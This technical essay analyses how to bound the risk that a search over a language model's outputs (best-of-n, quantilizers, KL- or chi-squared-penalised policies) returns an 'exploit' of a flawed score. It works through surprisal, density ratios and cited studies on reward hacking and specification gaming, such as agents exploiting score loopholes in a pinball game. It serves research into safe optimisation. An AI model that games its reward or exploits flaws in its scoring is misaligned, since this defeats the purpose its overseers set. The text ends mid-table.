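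The most probable sequence, 1,000 heads, is far outside the typical set, with a surprisal of only 152 bits. It is about 10⁹⁵ times as probable as any particular sequence with 100 tails, but there are about 10¹⁴⁰ such sequences. The chance of getting exactly 100 tails is therefore 4%, while the chance of getting none is about 1 in 6 × 10⁴⁵. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) points out that even if a coin lands heads only 51% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads.

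Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 1,000 times. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails has 500 tails and a surprisal of about 1,737 bits. A run of 900 heads followed by 100 tails has a surprisal of about 469 bits, the same as a typical sequence, even though nobody who saw it would believe the tosses were independent.

### Three proposed repairs

Three adjustments to the surprisal affect these sequences differently: dividing it by the length, subtracting the entropy, and subtracting the length of the shortest description (which gives the randomness deficiency).

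| Sequence | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal per toss | Surprisal minus entropy | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | about 469 | about 0.47 | about 0 | about 0 |
| All heads | 152 | 0.15 | −317 | somewhat under 152 |
| Strict alternation | 1,737 | 1.74 | +1,268 | somewhat under 1,737 |
| 900 heads, then 100 tails | 469 | 0.47 | 0 | somewhat under 469 |

Dividing surprisal by length lets us compare plans of different lengths. Otherwise, an ordinary sequence of 2,000 tosses looks twice as extreme as one of 1,000. Strict alternation stands out at 1.74 bits per toss, but someone who checks only for high values will rank all heads as the least suspicious sequence possible. The 900–100 sequence looks ordinary by this measure.

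A short stretch of odd behaviour may also not show up in the average. If 20 tails in a row appear among otherwise ordinary tosses, the total is about 526 bits, which is within the usual range, yet the chance of such a run is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The expected variation in the average depends on the number of tosses. An average of 0.55 bits per toss is less than one standard deviation above the mean for 100 tosses, but more than eight for 10,000.

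Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal gives a natural zero point, and a large difference in either direction counts as unusual. All heads and strict alternation are both unusual by this measure. Every arrangement of 900 heads and 100 tails has a difference of exactly zero, so none of them counts as unusual.

Randomness deficiency takes the arrangement into account. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) defines it as the output's surprisal in bits minus the length of the shortest program that prints the output. The program may use a description of the base distribution. Each of the three patterned sequences has a short program that prints it, so all three have a high deficiency. For an ordinary draw, the shortest program is about as long as the surprisal, so the deficiency is near zero.

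The measure comes with a guarantee. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program for x. Then

p(x) × 2^deficiency(x) = 2^−K(x)

The right-hand side sums to at most 1 over all outputs, provided no program is the beginning of another. So 2^deficiency averages at most 1 over draws from the base distribution, and a draw has a deficiency of m bits or more with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. A deficiency of 20 bits or more occurs in fewer than one draw in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues add that, apart from a constant, the deficiency is at least as high as any computable score with the same kind of guarantee.

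No program can calculate the shortest description of every sequence. The length of that description also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant. *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (2017) argues that this makes it unfair to compare that length with an ordinary code length.

Computable substitutes bring back some of the blind spots. Ebtekar and colleagues get a lower bound on the deficiency by describing a sequence in two steps, first stating the number of tails and then picking out the sequence from all those with that number. For the coin, the bound is about 140 bits for all heads, 730 for strict alternation and zero for the 900–100 sequence. *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) instead subtracts a sequence's compressed length from an entropy based on its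 own symbol frequencies. With a good compressor, this flags the 900–100 sequence but misses the all-heads sequence, because a sequence with only one symbol has zero entropy on this measure.

Real compressors can find simple patterns. Ebtekar and colleagues simulated a chain of four variables, each equal to the one before plus a random ten-digit number, and replaced one of the random numbers with a one-digit number. Using Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method that looks for repeated strings, they identified the altered variable in all 100 trials. They expect harder cases to need compressors closer to general AI. Even a perfect compressor would only find patterns, which a neat program that works properly also has.

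### Foreign images with high likelihoods

Researchers have tested similar ideas on images, to detect those unlike a model's training data. The obvious method is to train a generative model, which learns a probability distribution over images, and flag any image with a low likelihood. These models treat pixel values as continuous, so the likelihood is a probability density, but a high likelihood plays the same role as a low surprisal.

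The method can fail badly. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gives higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 photographs, yet it never generates anything resembling a house number. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers were like the run of 1,000 heads, high in likelihood but outside the typical set. They illustrated this with a bell-shaped distribution centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it because almost all samples lie at about the same large distance from the centre.

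The typicality test is a version of surprisal minus entropy. It averages the surprisal over a batch of images, subtracts the average for the training images and takes the absolute value. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold, which is set using held-out images of the kind the model was trained on. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

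The test failed where the average surprisals matched. One model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as pictures of clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 images in each. The test had a similar problem with CIFAR photographs when the model was trained on celebrity faces. Both are real examples of the problem that the 900–100 sequence illustrates.

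*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) explains the failures with the same identity that relates surprisal to KL divergence for a search. The average surprisal of foreign images is their KL divergence from the model plus their own entropy. Simple images such as house numbers probably have low entropy, so their average surprisal can be lower than that of familiar images even when their divergence is large. For example, a source that always gives 1,000 heads has a KL divergence of 152 bits from the biased coin and an entropy of zero, so its average surprisal is 152 bits. The coin's own sequences have a divergence of zero but average 469 bits. The typicality test subtracts the entropy of the familiar images, so a foreign source can still pass if its divergence and entropy add up to that amount.

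One remedy is to compare the model's likelihood with that of a second, more general model. The entropy of the foreign images then cancels on average, but the result depends on the second model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also acknowledge that entropy may not be the full explanation. If the model were perfect and the two kinds of image never overlapped, the foreign images would have infinite surprisal, so errors in the model probably contribute too.

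Newer image models have the same problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) measured how often a method ranks a random foreign image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood scored 0.105 against house numbers, and a single-image typicality test scored 0.790. Against celebrity faces, the typicality test scored 0.421, and the images it ranked as most unusual were CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. A method that corrects for image complexity, measured by PNG file size, scored 0.782 on house numbers with the CIFAR-10 model but 0.077 with a model trained on faces.

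Bomatter and colleagues did better by running the model backwards to turn each image into noise, then checking whether the noise looked like independent draws from a bell curve. This scored 0.946 against house numbers, but only 0.671 against faces. A comparable check for the coin would count the switches between heads and tails. An ordinary draw has about 180, while the 900–100 sequence has one. But such a check can find only the patterns that someone thought to look for. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes the related criticism that the likelihood repairs reduce everything to one or a few numbers.

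In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) used a separate image-recognition network to measure how closely each image resembled the familiar ones, and added more noise to those that resembled them less. This raised the score for likelihood on house numbers from 0.03 to 0.99. When they gave the model only the noise, without the images, the score was still 0.99. The similarity measure alone did just as well, so it probably supplied most of the useful information. Still, the experiment shows that the likelihood can respond to the amount of noise in an input without any information about what the image depicts.

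### Typical and untypical text

Tokens in a text depend on the ones before, so the argument for independent coin tosses doesn't apply directly to language models. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that does. At each step, the model's probability distribution for the next token has an entropy. When the model writes a long text, the surprisal per token is almost always close to the average of those entropies over the text. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) calls this tendency log-likelihood concentration.

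Texts written by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, two open language models, followed this rule. Under the Llama model, the surprisal of an article from *Harper's Magazine* was several standard deviations too high. The surprisal of excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* was too low, because the model had memorised them. Even so, the model would be unlikely to write them out word for word, since with a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would usually depart from the original after about 100 tokens. All three texts are good writing, but their surprisals fall on both sides of the typical range.

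Passing the test doesn't show that a text is good, either. Mudireddy and colleagues found that very long generated texts could be repetitive and ungrammatical while still following the rule. The expected surprisal depends on the text itself, so if a text gets stuck in a loop and the next token becomes easy to predict, the expected surprisal falls along with the actual surprisal.

The right entropy per token varies with the model and the position in the text, so using a fixed value would not solve this problem. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of choices for the next token, which is e raised to the entropy per token in nats. They found that training models to follow instructions and behave well cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Over a 200-token plan, a two-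 to fivefold cut lowers the entropy by about 140 to 320 nats. A surprisal that is ordinary for the original model could therefore be extreme for the tuned one.

The number of choices often fell as the text went on. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite trend. Entropy per step rose in generated text, while the same models' average surprisal on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Because the trend varies, anyone who subtracts an entropy has to measure it for the specific model, task and length.

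### When the most probable output is empty

The most probable text can be as unusual as the run of 1,000 heads, and the empty translations from the last section are an example. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found them by searching for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one so far. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens.

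Requiring translations to be more than a quarter as long as the English sentence didn't fix the problem, since many of the translations the search chose were then only 30–50% as long. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought the translations to about the right length. But on the sentences where the researchers could run this slower search, its translations scored slightly lower than those from ordinary beam search, 36.4 against 37.0 on a measure of overlap with human translations.

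The problem also occurred in a general language model, LLaMA-7B. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found that the model's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

They argue that even a perfect model can give its highest probability to a bad output. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a tiny fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has such a small probability that a bad output becomes the most probable one once that fraction exceeds about 8 in 10³⁰. Someone sampling from the model would still almost never see it. An empty answer with a probability of one in a billion has a surprisal of only about 21 nats, compared with about 200 for an ordinary plan.

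A low surprisal doesn't prove that an output is bad. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, the results were nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes that good text has a surprisal near the entropy, but other kinds of text can have that surprisal too.

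### Selection that leaves the surprisal unchanged

A search can select heavily without changing the distribution of the surprisal. Suppose the score is statistically independent of the surprisal under the base distribution. Best-of-n picks the winner by score alone, so for any n, the winner's surprisal has the same distribution as that of a single random draw.

With the biased coin, best-of-n over a million draws has a KL divergence of at most 18.5 bits whatever the score, but the surprisal of the returned sequence depends on the score. If the score is unrelated to the number of tails, the surprisal averages 469 bits. If the score is the number of heads, the returned sequence will have about 57 tails and a surprisal of about 330 bits. If the score is the number of tails, the returned sequence will have about 149 tails and a surprisal of about 620 bits.

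If score and surprisal are only weakly related, picking the draw with the best score shifts surprisal only slightly. If both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.1, the best of 128 draws has a surprisal about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average. For the coin, that is 8 bits, compared with a standard deviation of 30 bits for ordinary draws. The most extreme case is a search that always returns the same ordinary-looking sequence. Its KL divergence is about 469 bits, but the sequence has the same surprisal as one drawn without a search.

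Randomness deficiency can register this selection if the description is allowed to refer to the search. Someone who knows the output distribution q can encode a returned plan x in about −log₂ q(x) bits, by giving shorter codes to plans that the search returns more often. Subtracting this from the surprisal leaves

log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

This is the logarithm of the density ratio, and its average over the returned plans is the KL divergence. No code can be shorter on average than the entropy of q, so the average deficiency equals the KL divergence, apart from a constant. If the description must also specify the score, the deficiency may again fail to reveal the selection. For example, a 1,000-bit scoring program would add far more to the description than the 18.5 bits it saves in describing the best of a million draws.

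## What can be guaranteed before the search is run

Nobody can list every exploit of a real specification in advance, but knowing how a search works may still be enough to put an upper limit on the chance that it returns one. Let the exploit set E contain every exploit of a given specification. A single draw from the model is an exploit with probability p(E), and the search returns one with probability q(E). The aim is an upper limit on q(E) that depends on p(E) and how far the search departs from the model, but not on which outputs are exploits.

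### Limiting the density ratio

Suppose a search never returns any output more than M times as often as the model would write it. Adding up over the exploits gives

q(E) = Σ q(x) ≤ Σ M p(x) = M p(E)

For best-of-n, M is n. The search can return x only if at least one of its n draws is x, and the chance of that is at most n p(x). So

q(E) ≤ n p(E)

If exploits make up a millionth of the base distribution, the chance that best-of-100 returns an exploit is at most 1 in 10,000. This limit holds for any score, even one an adversary designed to favour exploits.

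The same argument applies when harms differ in size. If each output does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the average harm from the search's outputs is at most M times the average harm from the model's own.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of p(E). If people inspect m random draws and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that p(E) is below about 3/m. To show with the same confidence that best-of-100 has a risk of at most 1%, they would have to inspect about 30,000 draws and recognise any exploit among them.

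### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer, a search built around this limit. It ranks the model's outputs by score and returns a random one from the top fraction f of the base distribution, so each output in that fraction becomes 1/f times as probable as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, states that the average harm from choosing among the top 10% is at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

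Taylor also proved that no other search does better on these terms. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* explains the two parts of the argument. If a search raises the probability of some output by a factor of t, an adversary can put all the hidden cost on that output, and the average cost then rises by a factor of t. So the largest density ratio determines the worst case. If that ratio may not exceed t, a search gets the highest average score by raising the probability of the best outputs by a factor of t and dropping the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

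Best-of-100 and a quantilizer that uses the top 1% both have a maximum density ratio of 100, so they have the same worst-case guarantee. The quantilizer's output beats 99.5% of ordinary draws on average, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. The quantilizer looks riskier when judged by KL divergence, which is 4.6 nats for the quantilizer and 3.6 for best-of-100.

The guarantee about harm holds only if the hidden part of the outcome is harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that if hidden benefits can also be unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. A rare disaster and a rare windfall might cancel out in the base distribution, and a quantilizer could keep the disaster but drop the windfall. The limit on q(E) still holds, because it only concerns how often exploits occur.

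Carey also tried approximate quantilizers, which learned to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations on three simulated control tasks. Programs trained to maximise the score exploited loopholes in it on all three. In a pinball game, one trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these programs on every task, but imitating all the demonstrations worked slightly better than quantilizing on two of them. On the third, a hopping robot, a quantilizer using the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation. The learned quantilizers did not enforce the cap on the density ratio, so the experiments show that the idea can help in practice but do not test the theorem.

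### Searches that choose many times

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that density ratios multiply across choices. If each of ten choices in a row has a ratio of up to 10, the whole sequence can be up to 10 billion times as probable as under the base distribution.

The same happens in blockwise best-of-n. With 128 candidates for each of ten blocks, the density ratio for the finished plan can approach 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹. Suppose an exploit consists of ten blocks, each with a probability of 1/128 given the blocks before it, and that these blocks always score highest. The model would write this exploit about once in 10²¹ attempts, but the search finds each block 63% of the time and returns the whole exploit in 1% of runs. Best-of-1,280 on complete plans samples the same amount of text and would return the exploit less than once in 10¹⁷ runs.

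*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies quantilization to a whole policy (a rule for acting at every step) instead of to each step separately. It treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward at each step, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time. A per-step penalty covers harms that build up gradually, but not an exploit like the one above, which only exists once all ten blocks are in place.

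### A limit from KL divergence alone

Someone who knows only the KL divergence of a search can still limit q(E). Sort the outputs into two groups, exploits and everything else. Merging outputs into groups cannot increase the KL divergence, so

D(q‖p) ≥ q(E) log [q(E) / p(E)] + [1 − q(E)] log {[1 − q(E)] / [1 − p(E)]}

The terms on the right that involve only q(E) add up to minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q(E), which is at least −log 2. The term with 1 − p(E) in the denominator then contributes only a non-negative amount, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. This leaves

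q(E) ≤ [D(q‖p) + log 2] / log [1/p(E)]

The denominator is the surprisal of the exploit set as a whole, which is 9.2 nats if exploits make up 1 in 10,000 draws. This surprisal grows only logarithmically as exploits get rarer, so the limit falls slowly. For best-of-100, which has a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, the formula guarantees a risk of at most 1% only if p(E) is below about 1 in 10¹⁸⁷. The density ratio gives the same guarantee when p(E) is 1 in 10,000.

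A better proof would not give a much stronger guarantee in this case, because a KL divergence of only 3.55 nats is compatible with a high risk of exploits. If exploits make up 1 in 10,000 draws from the model, a search that returned them 46% of the time and otherwise resembled the model would have that divergence.

When the KL divergence is close to zero, the log 2 makes the formula needlessly weak. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit how much a search can raise the average reward. Applied to exploits, it gives

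q(E) ≤ p(E) + √[D(q‖p) / 2]

If exploits have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the KL divergence is 0.001 nats, this limit is 2.2%, while the formula with log 2 gives 7.5%.

### One exploit in 10,000

Suppose a model writes plans with a surprisal of about 200 nats each, and exploits have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, so there are roughly 10⁸³ different exploits. Suppose also that every exploit outscores every honest plan, and that the score is otherwise unrelated to surprisal. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever it draws at least one, so the true risk is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

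| Draws (n) | True risk | Limit from density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Limit from KL divergence | Surprisal of the plan (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 7.5% | about 200 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% | 3.6 | 47% | about 200 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% | 5.9 | 72% | about 200 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 8.2 | 97% | about 200 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | none | 10.5 | none | about 200 |

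The density ratio gives nearly the exact risk until n approaches 10,000. The surprisal does not change as the risk rises. The KL divergence does rise, but the risk goes from 1% to near certainty over only 6.9 nats, and the KL divergence at which this happens depends on p(E). If exploits were a million times rarer, the risk at a KL divergence of 10.5 nats would be about 1 in 100,000.

These are worst-case figures, because honest plans that score as well as the exploits would lower the risk. Even in the worst case, a larger search can be worthwhile up to a point, since the best honest plan improves with more draws. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point where true quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. They describe four patterns as n grows: true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then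 fall, or fall and then rise. The KL divergence and the average score go up in all four, so neither shows which pattern a search follows.

### A certificate for a single plan

If a search always returns the same plan y, its risk is either zero or one. The surprisal of y can sometimes settle which. If y is an exploit, it belongs to E, so p(E) is at least p(y). It follows that a plan more probable than the whole exploit set cannot be an exploit:

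if −log p(y) < log [1/p(E)], then y is not in E

This holds for any plan, however the search found it. For a deterministic search, the density ratio gives the same condition, because the ratio at y is 1/p(y).

The certificate is valid but almost never usable for long plans. If the probability of an exploit is 1 in 10,000, it covers only plans with a surprisal below 9.2 nats. A 200-token plan would have to average less than 0.046 nats per token, so a typical token would need a probability above 95%. Even the greedy text in the earlier example totals 60 nats. To certify a 200-nat plan, we would need to know that p(E) is below about 1 in 10⁸⁷. Inspecting a million draws without finding an exploit supports an upper limit of 3 in a million, which certifies plans up to 12.7 nats.

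A plan that fails the test may still be honest. In the example, a deterministic search has a surprisal and a KL divergence of about 200 nats whether it returns an honest plan or an exploit.

Penalising surprisal does not solve this problem. *When to use quantilization* points out that a search which maximises a mixture of score and log-probability still tends to settle on one fixed output, which could do unlimited hidden harm. In the example, the penalty is about the same for every plan, so the search still picks the exploit.

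### When a small KL divergence hides a large change

A low KL divergence can also be misleading. Suppose a policy copies the model 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time returns one fixed exploit that the model would write with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴³. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × log (0.01 / e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94 nats

Best-of-6 has about the same KL divergence as the policy, at most 0.96 nats. However, it would return this exploit with probability at most 6e⁻¹⁰⁰, while the policy returns it in 1% of runs. The policy makes the exploit about 10⁴¹ times as probable, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's outputs. The logarithm is about 95 nats and the exploit is only 1% of the outputs, so the exploit adds only about 0.95 nats to the divergence.

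The KL limit still holds here and caps the exploit's probability at 1.6%, close to the true 1%. For some purposes a 1% risk would be acceptable. But if the exploit is harmful enough to matter even at its tiny base probability, the policy multiplies its expected harm by 10⁴¹, and a KL divergence of 0.94 nats does not rule out such an increase.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used this kind of mixture to prove a theorem about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) scores a language model's outputs, and training raises the average score while penalising KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues asked whether the penalty prevents training from exploiting errors in the scores.

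The answer depends on the tail of the score distribution, which describes how quickly higher scores become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, e⁻ᵃᵗ. For such a distribution, Kwa and colleagues proved that some policy has an average score as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. The proof goes as follows:

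1. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same.
2. Each of those outputs scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average score.
3. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times log(1/P), where P is the base probability of a score above t.
4. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t rises, while the gain in the average stays at c or more.

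For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 1 in 10,000 adds about 150 to the average, with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. With a light tail, such as a chance of e⁻ᵗ, adding 100 to the average would require a KL divergence of at least 95 nats.

In the theorem's construction, the extreme outputs become rarer as t rises, so q(E) can be tiny. The policy's average score is enormous, even though it behaves almost exactly like the original model and its true quality is no better. Unless the rare outputs do harm in proportion to their scores, such a policy is more a waste of optimisation than a danger.

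Capping the density ratio doesn't restore the lost quality. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, which is equivalent to quantilizing. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality, raising the threshold eventually brings average true quality back to the original model's, because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme error. If the error has a light enough tail and true quality has no upper limit, average true quality instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

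That result depends on the error being independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve, and the score is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it has a large random error with mean zero and light tails. Almost all the highest scores come from these middling outputs when their errors are large and positive, so raising the threshold never lifts the average quality of the selected outputs much more than one standard deviation above the overall average.

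Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also used an optimisation program to search for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model, so a policy that returned it 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The policy's average score would have risen by less than 0.03, so it would have been a poor way to exploit this reward model. However, the researchers did not search all possible sequences, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

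### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

Chi-squared divergence penalises large density ratios much more than KL divergence does, because it averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work with the coverage coefficient:

C = Σ q(x) × [q(x) / p(x)]

They define the chi-squared divergence as (C − 1)/2, while others define it as C − 1. A small C means the model already gives reasonable probabilities to the outputs the search returns.

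For a deterministic search, q is 1 at the returned plan y and 0 elsewhere, so the sum has a single term and C = 1/p(y). *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses this form, averaged over prompts, for training a model to give its own most probable response. It proves that, in the worst case, any method that works by drawing samples needs at least a number proportional to C. For a plan with a surprisal of 200 nats, C is about 10⁸⁷.

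The logarithm of C is never less than the KL divergence and never more than the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The three can be close together or far apart:

| Search | KL divergence (nats) | log C | Log of the largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Copies the model 99% of the time | 0.94 | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Always returns the same 200-nat plan | 200 | 200 | 200 |

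Coverage exposes the policy that KL divergence missed. It adds nothing for a deterministic search, where all three numbers equal the surprisal.

Coverage also gives its own limit on the risk. Write q(x) as q(x)/√p(x) times √p(x), and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum over exploits:

q(E)² ≤ Σ [q(x)² / p(x)] × Σ p(x) ≤ C p(E)

So q(E) is at most √[C p(E)]. For best-of-n, C is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. If 1 in 10,000 draws is an exploit, the upper bound on the risk of selecting one from 100 draws is 7.1%. This is looser than the 1% bound from the density ratio but much tighter than the 47% bound from KL divergence. For 10,000 draws, the bound is 71% and the true risk is 63%, while the density ratio gives a bound of 100%.

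Huang and colleagues apply the same inequality to errors in a reward model. If the mean squared error is ε² on the model's own outputs, then the average error on the search's outputs is at most √(Cε²), up to a constant. They proved that, apart from constants, no search can guarantee a smaller loss than this relative to an ideal search with coverage C. Best-of-n can do worse, because its loss grows when n is too large and may shrink only as ε to the power 2/3 even with the best n. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 would then mean a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

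Their alternative search penalises chi-squared divergence. It sets the density ratio to (score − λ)/β, or to zero if that is negative, where β is the strength of the penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio therefore rises linearly with the score, whereas with a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 10 and β is 1, an output can become at most 11 times as probable with the chi-squared penalty and up to 22,000 times as probable with the KL penalty.

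On a set of school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the chi-squared search left it about the same. With the largest of the four reward models, both searches raised accuracy by 12–13%. The chi-squared penalty seems to matter most when the reward model is poor. Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each test, which requires knowing the true answers.

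The model must also give good plans some probability for a search to find them. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that this probability is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed, and that a model's cross-entropy (its average surprisal on real text) can be a poor guide to it. An average of logarithms can therefore hide the rare outputs that matter, whether they are good plans or exploits.

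### Best-of-n with a cap

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a measure that ignores density ratios below a chosen level M and counts only the excess above it:

E_M(q‖p) = Σ p(x) × max[q(x)/p(x) − M, 0]

This gives a limit on the risk almost immediately. For each exploit, q(x) is at most M p(x) plus that output's share of the excess, so

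q(E) ≤ M p(E) + E_M(q‖p)

If the density ratio never exceeds M, the last term is zero and the limit reduces to the one at the start of this section. For the policy that departs from the model 1% of the time, setting M to 1 gives a limit of p(E) plus 1%. This is informative even though the largest density ratio is about 10⁴¹.

Sriraman and Block then look for the search with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty of E_M times the maximum possible score. Moving probability onto an output already at the cap raises the penalty by at least as much as it can raise the average score, so exceeding the cap never helps. The best search therefore fills the top-scoring outputs up to the cap, which gives a quantilizer, the base distribution restricted to the top 1/M of scores.

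The search draws N outputs and returns one at random from the top N/M. Each draw has at most an M/N chance of being picked, so the density ratio is at most M, however many draws there are. In the example where 1 in 10,000 plans is an exploit, a search that draws 10,000 plans and picks one at random from the top 100 returns an exploit 1% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary best-of-10,000.

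The two papers disagree about whether best-of-n needs replacing, mainly because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward, while Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, which is how often the returned output beats an ordinary draw from the model. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal for the win rate, and that the chi-squared search can do far worse. But the win rate counts a disastrous output the same as a slightly disappointing one, so it is a poor measure where a few exploits could do most of the harm. For both measures, best-of-n gets worse if n is too large, and the capped version avoids that.

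The cap is more restrictive for long outputs. Sriraman and Block note that a good target distribution is then unlikely to have a small maximum density ratio. Suppose a better writer than the model makes each token of a good 200-token plan just 5% more probable. The whole plan is then about 17,000 times as probable, so a search with a cap of 100 must return it far less often than the better writer would.

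## How rare the score is, and who else reaches it

Surprisal ignores the score that a search used, and nobody can read a KL divergence off a single plan unless the search always returns the same one. The tail probability avoids both problems. It is the chance that one draw from the base distribution scores at least as well as the returned plan x:

T(x) = Σ p(y), summed over all outputs y that score at least as well as x

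Estimating the tail probability requires the model, the score and the plan, but no knowledge of how the search works. If 3 of 1,000 fresh draws from the model score at least as well as the plan, the tail probability is about 0.3%.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposes a measure of how strongly any process, from a human mind to natural selection, steers the world towards states that rank higher in a preference ordering. Yudkowsky divides the total number of possible states by the number that rank at least as high as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. Reaching a state in the top millionth counts as about 20 bits of optimisation power.

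Counting treats all states as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimisation power, because the default chance of doing at least that well is 1/4. If an action has uncertain results, the post averages the power over those results.

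For a search over a model's outputs, the default distribution is the base distribution and the score supplies the ranking, so

optimisation power(x) = −log T(x)

Optimisation power is the surprisal of the event that a draw scores at least as well as the plan, instead of the surprisal of the plan itself. The plan is one of the outputs in that event, so the event's probability T(x) is at least the plan's probability p(x), and the optimisation power never exceeds the plan's surprisal.

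### Comparison with the other two measures

In the eight-plan example, plan 5 has a surprisal of 3 bits whichever search returned it. Its optimisation power is 3 bits if it alone has the top score, 2 bits if it ties with plan 6, and zero if all eight tie. These values equal the KL divergences of the three searches, but an observer can calculate the optimisation power from plan 5 and the scores alone. It also stays the same if the programmer changes how the search breaks ties.

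For best-of-n the match is not exact. If no two outputs have the same score, the tail probability of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its negative logarithm follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 nat. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such values. The largest of n independent exponential values averages the harmonic number

Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

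| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average optimisation power (nats) | Surprisal of a 200-token plan (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | about 200 |
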